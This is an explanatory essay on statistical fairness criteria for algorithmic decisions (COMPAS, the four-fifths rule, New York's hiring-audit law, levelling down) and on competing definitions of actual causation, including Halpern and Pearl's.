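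A well-known example shows that a selection process can satisfy demographic parity and still be unfair. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues imagined an employer who wants to avoid hiring from a particular group. The employer interviews equal shares of that group and another, but deliberately picks weak candidates from the first and the best candidates from the second. The interviews satisfy demographic parity, and when the weak candidates do badly, the employer can cite their record as a reason not to hire from their group.

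Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness instead, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Two applicants' chances of getting a loan may differ by no more than the distance between the applicants, under some measure of how different people are. This rules out the employer's trick, since a strong candidate must have nearly the same chance of an interview as an equally strong candidate from the other group. But someone has to decide what makes two people similar for each task. If a bank's measure includes postcodes, people from rich and poor districts may count as very different even if they are equally likely to repay.

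Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that the decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. Checking this requires a model of what causes what, because being a woman may have affected other things on an application, such as gaps in employment, and those would have to be changed along with the word "woman". Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, note that the definition treats every effect of the sensitive attribute on the prediction as illegitimate. Growing up in France makes a person more likely to speak French, so a school that hires teachers of French for their fluency could violate counterfactual fairness with respect to national origin.

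Bian and You list 20 measures of fairness. Most handle only one sensitive attribute at a time, so a system could satisfy a measure for race and for sex separately while treating black women badly.

### Why equal reliability makes error rates unequal

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, derived the conflict behind the COMPAS dispute from simple counting. Let p be a group's base rate, D the detection rate, V the predictive value and F the classifier's false-positive rate. As a share of the whole group, the people whom the system flags correctly are p × D, and the people whom it flags wrongly are (1 − p) × F. The predictive value is the correct flags divided by all flags:

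V = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

Solving for F gives

F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × D.

If two groups have the same V and the same D, the last two factors are equal, so F depends only on p/(1 − p). The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher F.

For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the predictive value and detection rate are both 70% in each group.

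| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of these) | 350 | 210 |
| All flagged (so that 70% are correct) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Classifier's false-positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

A person in group 1 who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group 2, although the system detects the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags have the same predictive value. Any way of removing this gap has a drawback. Raising the false-positive rate in group 2 to 30% would mean flagging another 120 people who will not reoffend, and the predictive value there would fall to 50%. Lowering the rate in group 1 to 12.9% while keeping the predictive value at 70% would mean detecting only 30% of that group's reoffenders.

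In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for scores. It concerns three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the system predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let u be the average score of people with the outcome and v the average score of people without it. Then pu + (1 − p)v = p, which rearranges to

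v = p/(1 − p) × (1 − u).

If u and v are the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when u = 1 and v = 0. Everyone with the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. Darlington found the same two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction, for correlations in 1971. Flags have a third exception. A system that never flags anyone wrongly has V = 1 and F = 0 in every group, so it can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds even if it misses half of the reoffenders in each group.

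Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a different reason. The share of a group that a system flags is pD + (1 − p)F, or F + p(D − F), where p is the share of the group that has the trait being predicted, D is the share of those people who are flagged, and F is the share of everyone else who is flagged. Equalized odds requires D and F to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the shares flagged can be equal, as demographic parity requires, only if D = F, and then a flag carries no information about who has the trait. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) derives this result graphically and illustrates it with an imaginary bank. A third of the bank's older mortgage applicants and a tenth of its younger ones repay on time. Its program selects 30% of the good borrowers and 30% of the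 bad ones in both age groups, which satisfies both definitions but is no better than selecting applicants at random.

Many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity because an auditor can check it without knowing who would have repaid. Bargh and colleagues, who work at a research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, recommend first comparing the groups' base rates, because if these differ, enforcing demographic parity will make the error rates unequal or the predictions useless.

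### What follows from the theorems

People agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what it means for fairness. One common view is that "fair" has several meanings, like "confirms" in Carnap's case, and each formula captures one of them. A judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which is the predictive value. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being flagged anyway. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that predictive parity concerns what we should believe about people, while error rates are more relevant to how we should treat them. If this is right, the theorems show that an institution can't give everyone everything they might reasonably ask for, not that fairness is incoherent. Linn and Darlington took the same view of tests.

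The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that most of these formulas aren't requirements of fairness. His argument uses people in different rooms who each hold a coin with a known bias. Suppose that in room A, ten coins have an 80% chance of landing heads and ten have a 20% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. A program reads each coin's bias correctly and predicts heads if the chance is above half. On average, its predictions of heads are right 80% of the time in room A and 60% of the time in room B. It wrongly predicts heads for 20% of the coins that land tails in room A and 40% of those in room B.

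The program therefore violates both predictive parity and equalized odds, even though the two rooms have the same base rate. Yet it ignores which room a person is in and uses the best information anyone could have, so it's hard to see how it treats anybody unfairly. In the terms used for other concepts, the program is a false negative of both definitions. Hedden considered 11 criteria and concluded that only calibration could be a requirement of fairness, so he saw no dilemma in the theorems.

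Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts had described a more realistic case of the same kind in a 2008 psychology paper, *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*. Suppose a test measures an ability in the same way in two groups, so that people of equal ability have the same chance of passing. If one group has higher ability on average, the test will generally pass a larger share of its qualified members, because more of them are well above the threshold, where the test rarely makes mistakes. The error rates differ because ability is distributed differently in the two groups, not because the test treats equally able people differently.

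Eleonora Viganò and colleagues replied in 2022 that people differ from the coins in Hedden's example. Nobody can read a defendant's true chance of reoffending from a label. A program estimates it from the records of people who resemble the defendant in respects chosen by the program's designers. If they choose information that works well for white defendants but poorly for black ones, that choice may cause the error rates to differ. Hedden's example involves no such choice, so it can't show that differences in error rates are harmless in practice.

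I think both arguments succeed, because they address different claims. The coin example shows that unequal error rates don't prove a system is unfair. But unequal rates can still be evidence of unfairness, and they are a reason to look for the cause. Calibration doesn't prove a system is fair, either. In the example with two groups of 1,000, a program could give everyone in group 2 a score of 0.3 without looking at their records. The scores would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but unfair to its many low-risk members if the program assessed people in group 1 individually.

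Other researchers accept the criteria but think that the conflict matters less in practice than the theorems suggest. The theorems are about exact equality, and few people would object to a difference of one or two percentage points. In 2023 Andrew Bell and colleagues found that many possible classifiers satisfy several criteria at once to within a small margin of error, even when base rates differ moderately. By Chouldechova's formula, the gap between two groups' false-positive rates is small when their base rates are close or the predictive value is high. With base rates of 50% and 45%, and a predictive value and detection rate of 70%, the false-positive rates are 30% and 24.5%. With base rates of 50% and 30%, but a predictive value and detection rate of 95%, they are 5% and 2.1%.

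COMPAS predicted imperfectly, and base rates differed between black and white defendants. If its predictive value had been 61% and its detection rate 65% for both races, the difference in base rates alone would have produced false-positive rates of about 44% for black defendants and 27% for white defendants. This difference is most of the gap that ProPublica reported.

Ben Green argued in 2022 that the dilemma arises from looking at a single decision in isolation. Researchers assume that a court will jail the people the program flags, then ask how to distribute the mistakes. Green would first ask why the base rates differ and whether the court could respond to risk in a less harmful way. For example, some defendants miss court dates because they lack transport or childcare. If the court offered flagged defendants help instead of detaining them, a mistaken flag would do little harm, and a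 difference in false-positive rates between groups would matter much less.

This advice is useful wherever an institution can change what happens to the people it flags, though it doesn't refute the theorems, since the rates would still be unequal. It helps less when what the institution distributes is scarce. Cole's college could teach its students better or try to expand, but while it has 100 places for 500 applicants, it must still choose whom to reject.

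## Did fairness formulas lead to fairer decisions?

Fairness formulas have helped researchers find unequal treatment that institutions had overlooked. There is much less evidence that decisions become fairer when a developer or a law requires a system to satisfy a fairness formula. Forcing error rates to be equal across groups can even harm the group it is meant to protect.

### The cost of equal error rates

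Before a trial, a judge has to weigh the harm of detaining a defendant against the crime that detention might prevent. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) turn this into a rule in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Suppose preventing a violent crime does b units of good, detaining someone does c units of harm, and the defendant would commit such a crime with probability r if released. Detention does more good than harm when r × b is greater than c, so the judge should detain everyone whose risk exceeds c/b, whatever their group. If preventing one crime does twice as much good as one detention does harm, the threshold is 50%.

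This rule usually makes error rates unequal. For example, suppose that every defendant has either a 60% or a 20% risk, and that the judge detains those at 60%:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk defendants (detained) | 500 | 400 |
| Low-risk defendants (released) | 500 | 600 |
| Defendants who would not offend if released | 600 | 640 |
| Detained defendants who would not have offended | 200 | 160 |
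| Classifier's false-positive rate | 33% | 25% |

To lower the rate in group 1 to 25%, the judge would have to release 125 of its high-risk members. Of these, 50 would do no harm and 75 would commit violent crimes. By the judge's own standard, 75 crimes are worse than 125 detentions. Most victims of violence know their attacker, so many of the victims would probably also belong to group 1. The judge could instead raise the rate in group 2 to 33%, but only by detaining about 67 low-risk people, 53 of whom would have done no harm.

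Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same problem in the Broward County records that ProPublica had used. If the right risk threshold is 25%, the least harmful way to equalise the rates is to detain white defendants above about 17% and black defendants above about 31%. (Their text swaps these two figures, but their conclusion requires this order.) The thresholds would then be too strict for white defendants and too lenient for black defendants, which would make black neighbourhoods less safe.

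A change that hurts a group can lower the false-positive rate for that group. Suppose police arrest another 200 harmless members of group 1 for minor drug offences, and the judge releases them all. The judge still wrongly detains 200 people, but now out of 800 who would not offend instead of 600, so the rate falls from 33% to 25% and matches group 2's.

All this assumes the estimated risks are right. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that police arrest black people more often than white people for the same minor offences, so a program trained on arrests may overestimate black people's risk. In that case, releasing the 125 would lead to fewer than 75 crimes and might be the right decision. They recommend predicting arrests for violent crimes, which researchers think are less distorted.

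They also criticise the simplest fairness rule, hiding sex and race from the program. In Broward County, fewer than half of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A judge who relied on the score would detain some women who were less dangerous than men the judge released. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

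### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues proved a more general result about definitions based on cause and effect. Their example is a college with limited places. Counterfactual equalized odds applies equalized odds to whether an applicant would graduate if admitted. Path-specific fairness requires that race not affect admission through certain routes, such as access to coaching for the entrance test. Counterfactual fairness is the special case in which race must not affect admission through any route.

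The theorem covers both of these definitions and a third, conditional principal fairness, which compares applicants for whom admission would make the same difference. For almost every population of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of the three is worse than some other affordable policy in the eyes of every stakeholder considered. The theorem assumes that:

- the stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting if there is room, and on how to rank applicants within each racial group, so they can disagree only about how to weigh applicants of different groups against each other;
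- the value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so no sizeable block of applicants has exactly the same value, and each group includes some applicants worth admitting;
- where a definition compares applicants within categories, there are finitely many categories, and each can include members of every group.

"Almost every" means that exceptions exist but would have zero probability if someone picked a population at random.

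In a simulation with 100,000 invented applicants, for every policy that satisfied these definitions, another would have given the college both more graduates and a more diverse class. Path-specific fairness did worst, because it forced the college to admit students by lottery. The definition requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people that applicant might have been in another racial group, who could have had any test score. For the applicant with the highest chance, the average can equal that maximum only if everyone in it has the same chance. Repeating the argument shows that all applicants must have the same chance.

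The theorem does not apply to a weaker definition, counterfactual predictive parity, which requires only that rejected applicants of each race would have graduated at the same rate. Some of the best policies can satisfy this definition, but none can in a standard model where one group has a lower average graduation rate.

The theorem assumes that stakeholders care only about which applicants the college admits. It leaves out people who think it wrong in itself for equally able applicants to have different chances, and who might accept fewer graduates to prevent it. The theorem therefore shows that these definitions require a sacrifice, but it can't show that the sacrifice is too great.

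The policies that best balance fairness and performance may be illegal. Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best trade-offs come from setting a separate threshold for each group, whatever technique the developer uses. American universities can't openly set thresholds by race, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

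### Levelling down

A system can also achieve equality by treating the better-off group worse, which philosophers call levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with a program that predicts lung cancer. Suppose it detects 80% of future cancers in white patients and 60% in black patients. By flagging more borderline black patients, the hospital raises their rate to 70%, but it can't go further without an unacceptable number of false alarms. The only way left to close the gap is to flag fewer white patients, until their rate also falls to 70%. For every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, the program then misses another 100, and no black patient benefits.

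Software does this because developers usually set it to close the gap while keeping overall accuracy as high as possible. Changing the borderline predictions in both groups reduces accuracy the least, so the program raises one group's figure and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both did this. The toolkits' standard reports showed only the size of the gap, so a user could not see that one group was worse off than before. In image recognition, Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate in every group.

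Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead. If the hospital requires a detection rate of at least 70%, white patients keep their 80%. To meet a minimum of 80%, it has to flag more black patients and pay for the extra scans. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) suggest allowing small gaps between groups, of say five percentage points. This also helps, but less, because the program in the cancer example could still reduce detection among white patients to 75%.

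Levelling down is therefore an objection to making equality the only goal, and a better formula can avoid it. But someone still has to choose the minimum, and if the hospital can scan only a fixed number of people, every extra black patient it scans takes the place of someone else.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical standard of fairness came from American employment law. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against the Duke Power Company, which promoted only employees with a high school diploma. The requirement excluded many black workers and had little to do with the job. The Court held that a practice can be illegal because of its unjustified effect on a group ("disparate impact"), even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate.

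In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies published a guideline for spotting disparate impact. If a group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies would generally treat that as evidence of disparate impact. For example, if an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

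A low ratio was only a reason to investigate. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that courts give more weight to whether the difference could be due to chance, and that an employer can defend a practice by showing that the business needs it. The ratio is a poor guide to whether chance explains a difference. If an employer hires three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but the groups differ by only one hire. If it hires 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, above the 0.8 threshold, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

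In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the guideline into a definition. A set of decisions has disparate impact if

P(favourable decision | minority) / P(favourable decision | majority) ≤ 0.8.

This measure applies to any decision, not only hiring, and it compares the minority with the majority instead of with the most successful group, so it misses any disadvantage to the majority. Like Thorndike's rule, it can also give different results depending on whether it is applied to acceptances or rejections. If a bank accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, but the second group is five times as likely to be rejected.

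Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits, and six suggested the 80% threshold. One of them, Aequitas, also applied it to other measures, such as the classifier's false-positive rate, and showed users a passing result. Fairlearn did not suggest a threshold, but one data scientist who looked for one there copied the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit instead. People had downloaded the toolkits at least 600,000 times by early 2022. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) still treats the 80% rule as an established standard.

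The legal doctrine behind it has lost federal support. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, and the EEOC then decided to close pending complaints that relied on it alone. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. These actions did not change the Civil Rights Act, which has explicitly prohibited unjustified disparate impact in employment since Congress amended it in 1991. Applicants can still sue, but they are less likely to get federal help. European Union law prohibits indirect discrimination, a similar concept, without setting a numerical threshold.

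### New York's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on hiring software to commission an independent audit of it every year, publish the ratios of selection rates by sex and race, and notify applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer with a low ratio doesn't have to change anything.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. Nearly all the published audits gave ratios above 0.8, but this isn't strong evidence of fair hiring, since employers with worse results had good reason not to publish them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024)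 cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The state's Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

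Even if every employer complied, audits could miss bias because of the formula the city chose for software that scores applicants. Auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose half the men score 95 and half score 30, while half the women score 60 and half score 40. Half of each group is above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1, a perfect result, but an employer who interviews only people scoring above 90 will interview no women. A 2023 critique, *Local Law 144*, makes this objection and shows that the formula can also miss bias in real recruitment data.

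### Criticism from social science

In 2019 Andrew Selbst and four colleagues argued that fairness belongs to the whole institution that makes a decision, including its staff and procedures, and that researchers were wrong to look for it in software alone. They described five common mistakes, or "traps":

- ignoring the people who act on a program's output;
- moving a program to a setting it was not designed for;
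- assuming that mathematics can capture all of what fairness means;
- overlooking how a new program changes people's behaviour;
- assuming that the best solution must be a technical one.

The four-fifths ratio is a good example of a tool being used outside its original setting. Two of the five researchers, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had worked on the 2015 paper that turned the ratio into a definition.

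An audit of Barcelona's public employment agency supports the criticism. The agency's staff search a commercial database for candidates and send employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022 and found no significant overall difference between men and women. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate. The records included no candidates aged 55 or over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Testing the search software alone could not have explained these gaps, because employers and staff also influenced the results. The gaps do not prove discrimination, because the records did not include candidates' qualifications.

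Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, add that a formula named after a value can give the false impression that a system already respects that value. Jacobs and Wallach would test both a fairness formula and the quantity a program predicts as they would any other measure, by checking whether the number agrees with other evidence about the same thing and what happens when people act on it.

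### What the formulas exposed

A study of American health care shows why it matters what a program predicts. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that a large hospital used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, which served as a measure of need. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the program was roughly calibrated for cost. But at the score that gave patients automatic entry, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

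The costs were misleading because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because black patients had worse access to care. If the hospital had chosen equally sick patients regardless of race, the share of black patients among those automatically selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers and the program's manufacturer changed the target to a combination of cost and health, the excess illness among black patients compared with white patients with the same score fell by 84%.

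This case supports both the formulas and their critics. An auditor who checked whether the program was calibrated for cost would have approved it, but checking calibration for illness exposed the fault. The formula was useful once someone had asked whether cost was the right thing to predict. To use Corbett-Davies and Goel's threshold, a court must say how many detentions it would accept to prevent one crime, which judges otherwise decide without stating. Formulas also let outsiders check an institution's decisions from its records, as ProPublica did.

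### The missing field evidence

Most research on fairness formulas has tested them on old records instead of observing what happens to people. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies. Academics alone wrote 82 of them, and only 11 concerned tools that were fully developed or proven in operation. About half used the same set of American census records on income, and 30 used the COMPAS data. Even Obermeyer's 84% was calculated from patients' records, so it doesn't show how many more black patients received care.

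Better evidence would compare who received jobs, loans or treatment before and after an institution adopted a formula, and make the same comparison at similar institutions that did not adopt one. New York's law might have made this possible, but nobody has a complete list of the employers that use hiring software. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination or increased it. In 2026 the city passed another law ordering a study of how such tools affect employees. To answer the question, the city would need hiring records from employers that have never published an audit.

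## Why is there still no agreed definition of what caused an event?

Medical researchers largely agree on how to test whether a drug cures a disease, but there is much less agreement on what it means to say that the drug cured a particular patient, who might have recovered anyway. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) contrasts the general causal claim "smoking causes lung cancer" with "David's smoking caused his cancer", which identifies an actual cause, a particular event that brought about another. The main definitions of general causation lead to much the same methods. Philosophers and computer scientists have been proposing definitions of actual causes, and finding counterexamples to them, since the 1970s.

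### General causal claims

The statistician Donald Rubin developed the potential-outcomes framework in the 1970s, building on work by Jerzy Neyman. It gives each patient i two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with a drug and Yᵢ(0) without it, and defines the drug's effect on that patient as Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, because the patient either takes the drug or doesn't. But researchers can estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], by assigning the drug at random, because the two groups then otherwise differ only by chance.

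Judea Pearl's structural causal models instead give each variable an equation that determines its value from other variables and from background factors outside the model. Suppose the severity of an illness, S, affects both whether a doctor prescribes a drug, D, and whether the patient recovers, R. The equations for D and R are D = f(S, U₁) and R = g(S, D, U₂), where U₁ and U₂ are background factors. To calculate what would happen if everyone took the drug, Pearl replaces the equation for D with D = 1 and leaves the equation for R unchanged. He writes this change as do(D = 1).

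An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Mild cases who recover | Severe cases who recover | All who recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 180 of 200 (90%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |
| Without the drug | 640 of 800 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |

The drug seems harmful overall, but only because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. If U₁ and U₂ are unrelated, the model gives

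P(R | do(D = 1)) = Σₛ P(R | D = 1, S = s) × P(S = s) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%.

The same calculation without the drug gives 60%, so the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points. A statistician who prefers potential outcomes would instead assume that, among equally sick patients, the doctor's choice is unrelated to how each patient would fare with or without the drug. This assumption leads to the same formula and answer.

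Every structural causal model determines a set of potential outcomes, since one can change the equations and calculate what would happen to each person. In 2023 Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard worked out when a set of potential outcomes can come from a structural causal model. The outcomes have to obey certain rules, one of which is that fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. This rule can fail if a variable is too coarse. Suppose a man's total cholesterol is 200, and a treatment would keep it at 200 but replace "good" cholesterol with "bad". His risk of heart disease would rise even though his total stayed the same. Ibeling and Icard proved that any set of potential outcomes that breaks the rules is a simplified description of some set that obeys them. For cholesterol, the fuller description would record the two types separately.

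In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) constructed a more general framework that includes both of these, partly because the older frameworks don't easily handle variables that affect each other, such as supply and demand, or processes that change continuously. They consider the older frameworks useful and don't want to replace them.

Researchers can use these methods while disagreeing about what a cause is. The statistician Philip Dawid has argued that researchers can measure a treatment's effects by predicting the results of each available decision, without imagining what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. But someone who agrees with Dawid and someone who agrees with Rubin can run the same randomised trial and report the same average effect.

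The economist Clive Granger proposed a weaker definition in 1969, for data recorded over time. A series X "Granger-causes" a series Y if the past of X improves predictions of Y that already use Y's own past:

σ²(Y | past of X and Y) < σ²(Y | past of Y),

where σ² is the average squared error of the best prediction. Granger intended the predictions to use all other relevant information as well, but in practice researchers include only the series they have.

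This definition has both false positives and false negatives. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure precedes both. If a thermostat keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees, the heater's past output doesn't help to predict the temperature, though the room would be cold without the heater. Economists kept the test because it requires no causal model and because a good early indicator is useful even if it isn't a cause. They usually write "Granger-causes" instead of "causes", a separate name that, like Carnap's "Piscis", helps people avoid confusing the new concept with the old one.

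### The but-for test and the two rocks

Courts have long had to decide what caused a particular injury. According to Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), perhaps their most widely used test is the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened but for the act. David Hume defined a cause similarly in 1748.

The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the outcome anyway. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. The forest would still have burned without the match, and it would still have burned without the lightning, so by the test neither caused the fire.

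The standard counterexample to the but-for test is a story about two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers hadn't. Almost everyone says that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not. Under the but-for test, neither throw caused the bottle to break, because it would have broken even if only one child had thrown.

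The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a partial solution in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains it with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. Assassin A fires and kills him, and B holds back. The death doesn't depend on A's taking aim, because B would have fired if A hadn't. But the flight of A's bullet depends on A's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet's flight, because B has already held back by then. Lewis counted A's taking aim as a cause because a chain of such dependences connects it to the death.

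This doesn't work for the rocks, because Billy throws his too. If Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so the shattering doesn't depend on any step that links it to Suzy's throw. Lewis replaced his theory in 2000, partly because of such problems.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used structural causal models to define actual causes in 2001. They revised their definition in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. In all three versions, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions. (X can be one variable or several.)

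- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: φ depends on X in a way that each version specifies differently.
- AC3: X = x includes nothing superfluous. If dropping a cigarette caused a fire, "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" does not count as a cause.

Halpern and Pearl's model of the rocks has five variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS whether the bottle shatters. The equations are:

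- SH = 1 if ST = 1;
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0;
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1.

In the story, every variable is 1 except BH, because Billy's rock arrives too late. In a simpler model with only the throws and the bottle, the children's roles would be identical, so no definition applied to that model could tell them apart.

**The 2001 version.** AC2 has two parts. Part (a) is the but-for test in an imagined situation. For some set W of other variables, some values w and some alternative x′,

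[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ,

which means that φ would not happen if someone set X to x′ and W to w. For Suzy, imagine that Billy doesn't throw (BT = 0). The bottle then shatters if she throws and survives if she doesn't.

By itself, part (a) would also make Billy's throw a cause, since one can equally imagine that Suzy doesn't throw. Part (b) prevents this by requiring that, in the imagined situation, X = x still produces φ even after resetting any of the remaining variables to their actual values. If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and BH is reset to its actual value of 0, Billy's rock misses and the bottle survives, so his throw fails part (b). Suzy's throw passes because SH was 1 in the actual story.

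**The 2005 version.** In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a false positive in the 2001 definition. In their example, a prisoner dies (D) if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun, so D = (A and B) or C. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner (A = 1, B = 0, C = 1). A's loading didn't cause the death, because nobody fired that gun. But if B had shot and C hadn't, the death would have depended on whether A loaded the gun. The example also meets part (b) of the 2001 definition, which therefore counts A's loading as a cause.

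The 2005 version requires part (b) to hold even if one makes only some of the imagined changes to W. If C doesn't shoot but B behaves as he really did, the prisoner survives even though A loaded the gun. A is therefore no longer a cause under this version.

This repair unexpectedly allowed two events to be a cause together when neither is a cause alone. Under the 2001 definition, a cause is always a single variable taking a single value. Halpern and Pearl stated in 2005 that this was still true of the revised definition, but Halpern found in 2008 that it wasn't.

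**Normality.** Other counterexamples showed a deeper problem. In one, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard who doesn't know this adds an antidote, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause the survival, but the 2005 definition counts it as a cause because survival would have depended on the antidote if the assassin had used the poison.

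The coffee and forest fire examples have the same equation. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and both are true. The forest burns if there is lightning or a match, and both are present. People call the lightning a cause of the fire but don't call the antidote a cause of the survival. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat the two examples alike, so it cannot match both judgements.

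Halpern therefore added information about what is normal. He drew on a finding from psychology that when people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they tend to change what was unusual about it. If a man leaves work at 5:30 as always and gets home late because of heavy traffic, people blame the traffic, not his failure to leave at 5:20. Halpern's proposal allows only imagined situations that are at least as normal as the actual one. Poisoning someone's coffee is abnormal, so one cannot imagine a poisoning to argue that the antidote was a cause.

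Taking normality into account didn't solve every problem. Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train along the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin further on. If both tracks are clear, the train arrives either way. Under the 2005 definition, the flip can still count as a cause of the arrival, because the definition lets us suppose that the left track is blocked. Normality rules this out. But if both tracks are blocked, the flip counts as a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because we can suppose that the left track is clear. Normality doesn't rule this out, since a clear track is more normal than a blocked one.

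**The 2015 version.** Halpern's latest version no longer allows W to take imagined values. One may only hold variables fixed at their actual values, w*:

[X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ.

Part (b) is now unnecessary because it follows automatically. In the rock example, BH is held at its actual value of 0, since Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle, and the bottle therefore shatters whether or not he throws, whichever variables are held at their actual values.

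The 2015 version also handles the prisoner and the train correctly, and it avoids an absurd result about elections. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2005 definition, the 17 people who voted for A are causes of the victory and the two who voted for B are not. But if there is a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, the 2005 definition makes B's two voters causes of A's victory. It allows us to imagine that eight of A's voters switch to C, which leaves A with nine votes and C with eight. If one of B's voters also switched to C, there would be a tie, so A's victory depends on that person's vote for B. The 2015 version doesn't allow the eight imaginary switches.

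The new version is also easier to compute. Checking whether a single variable is a cause is about as hard as satisfiability, while computer scientists believe the same check is harder under the 2001 version.

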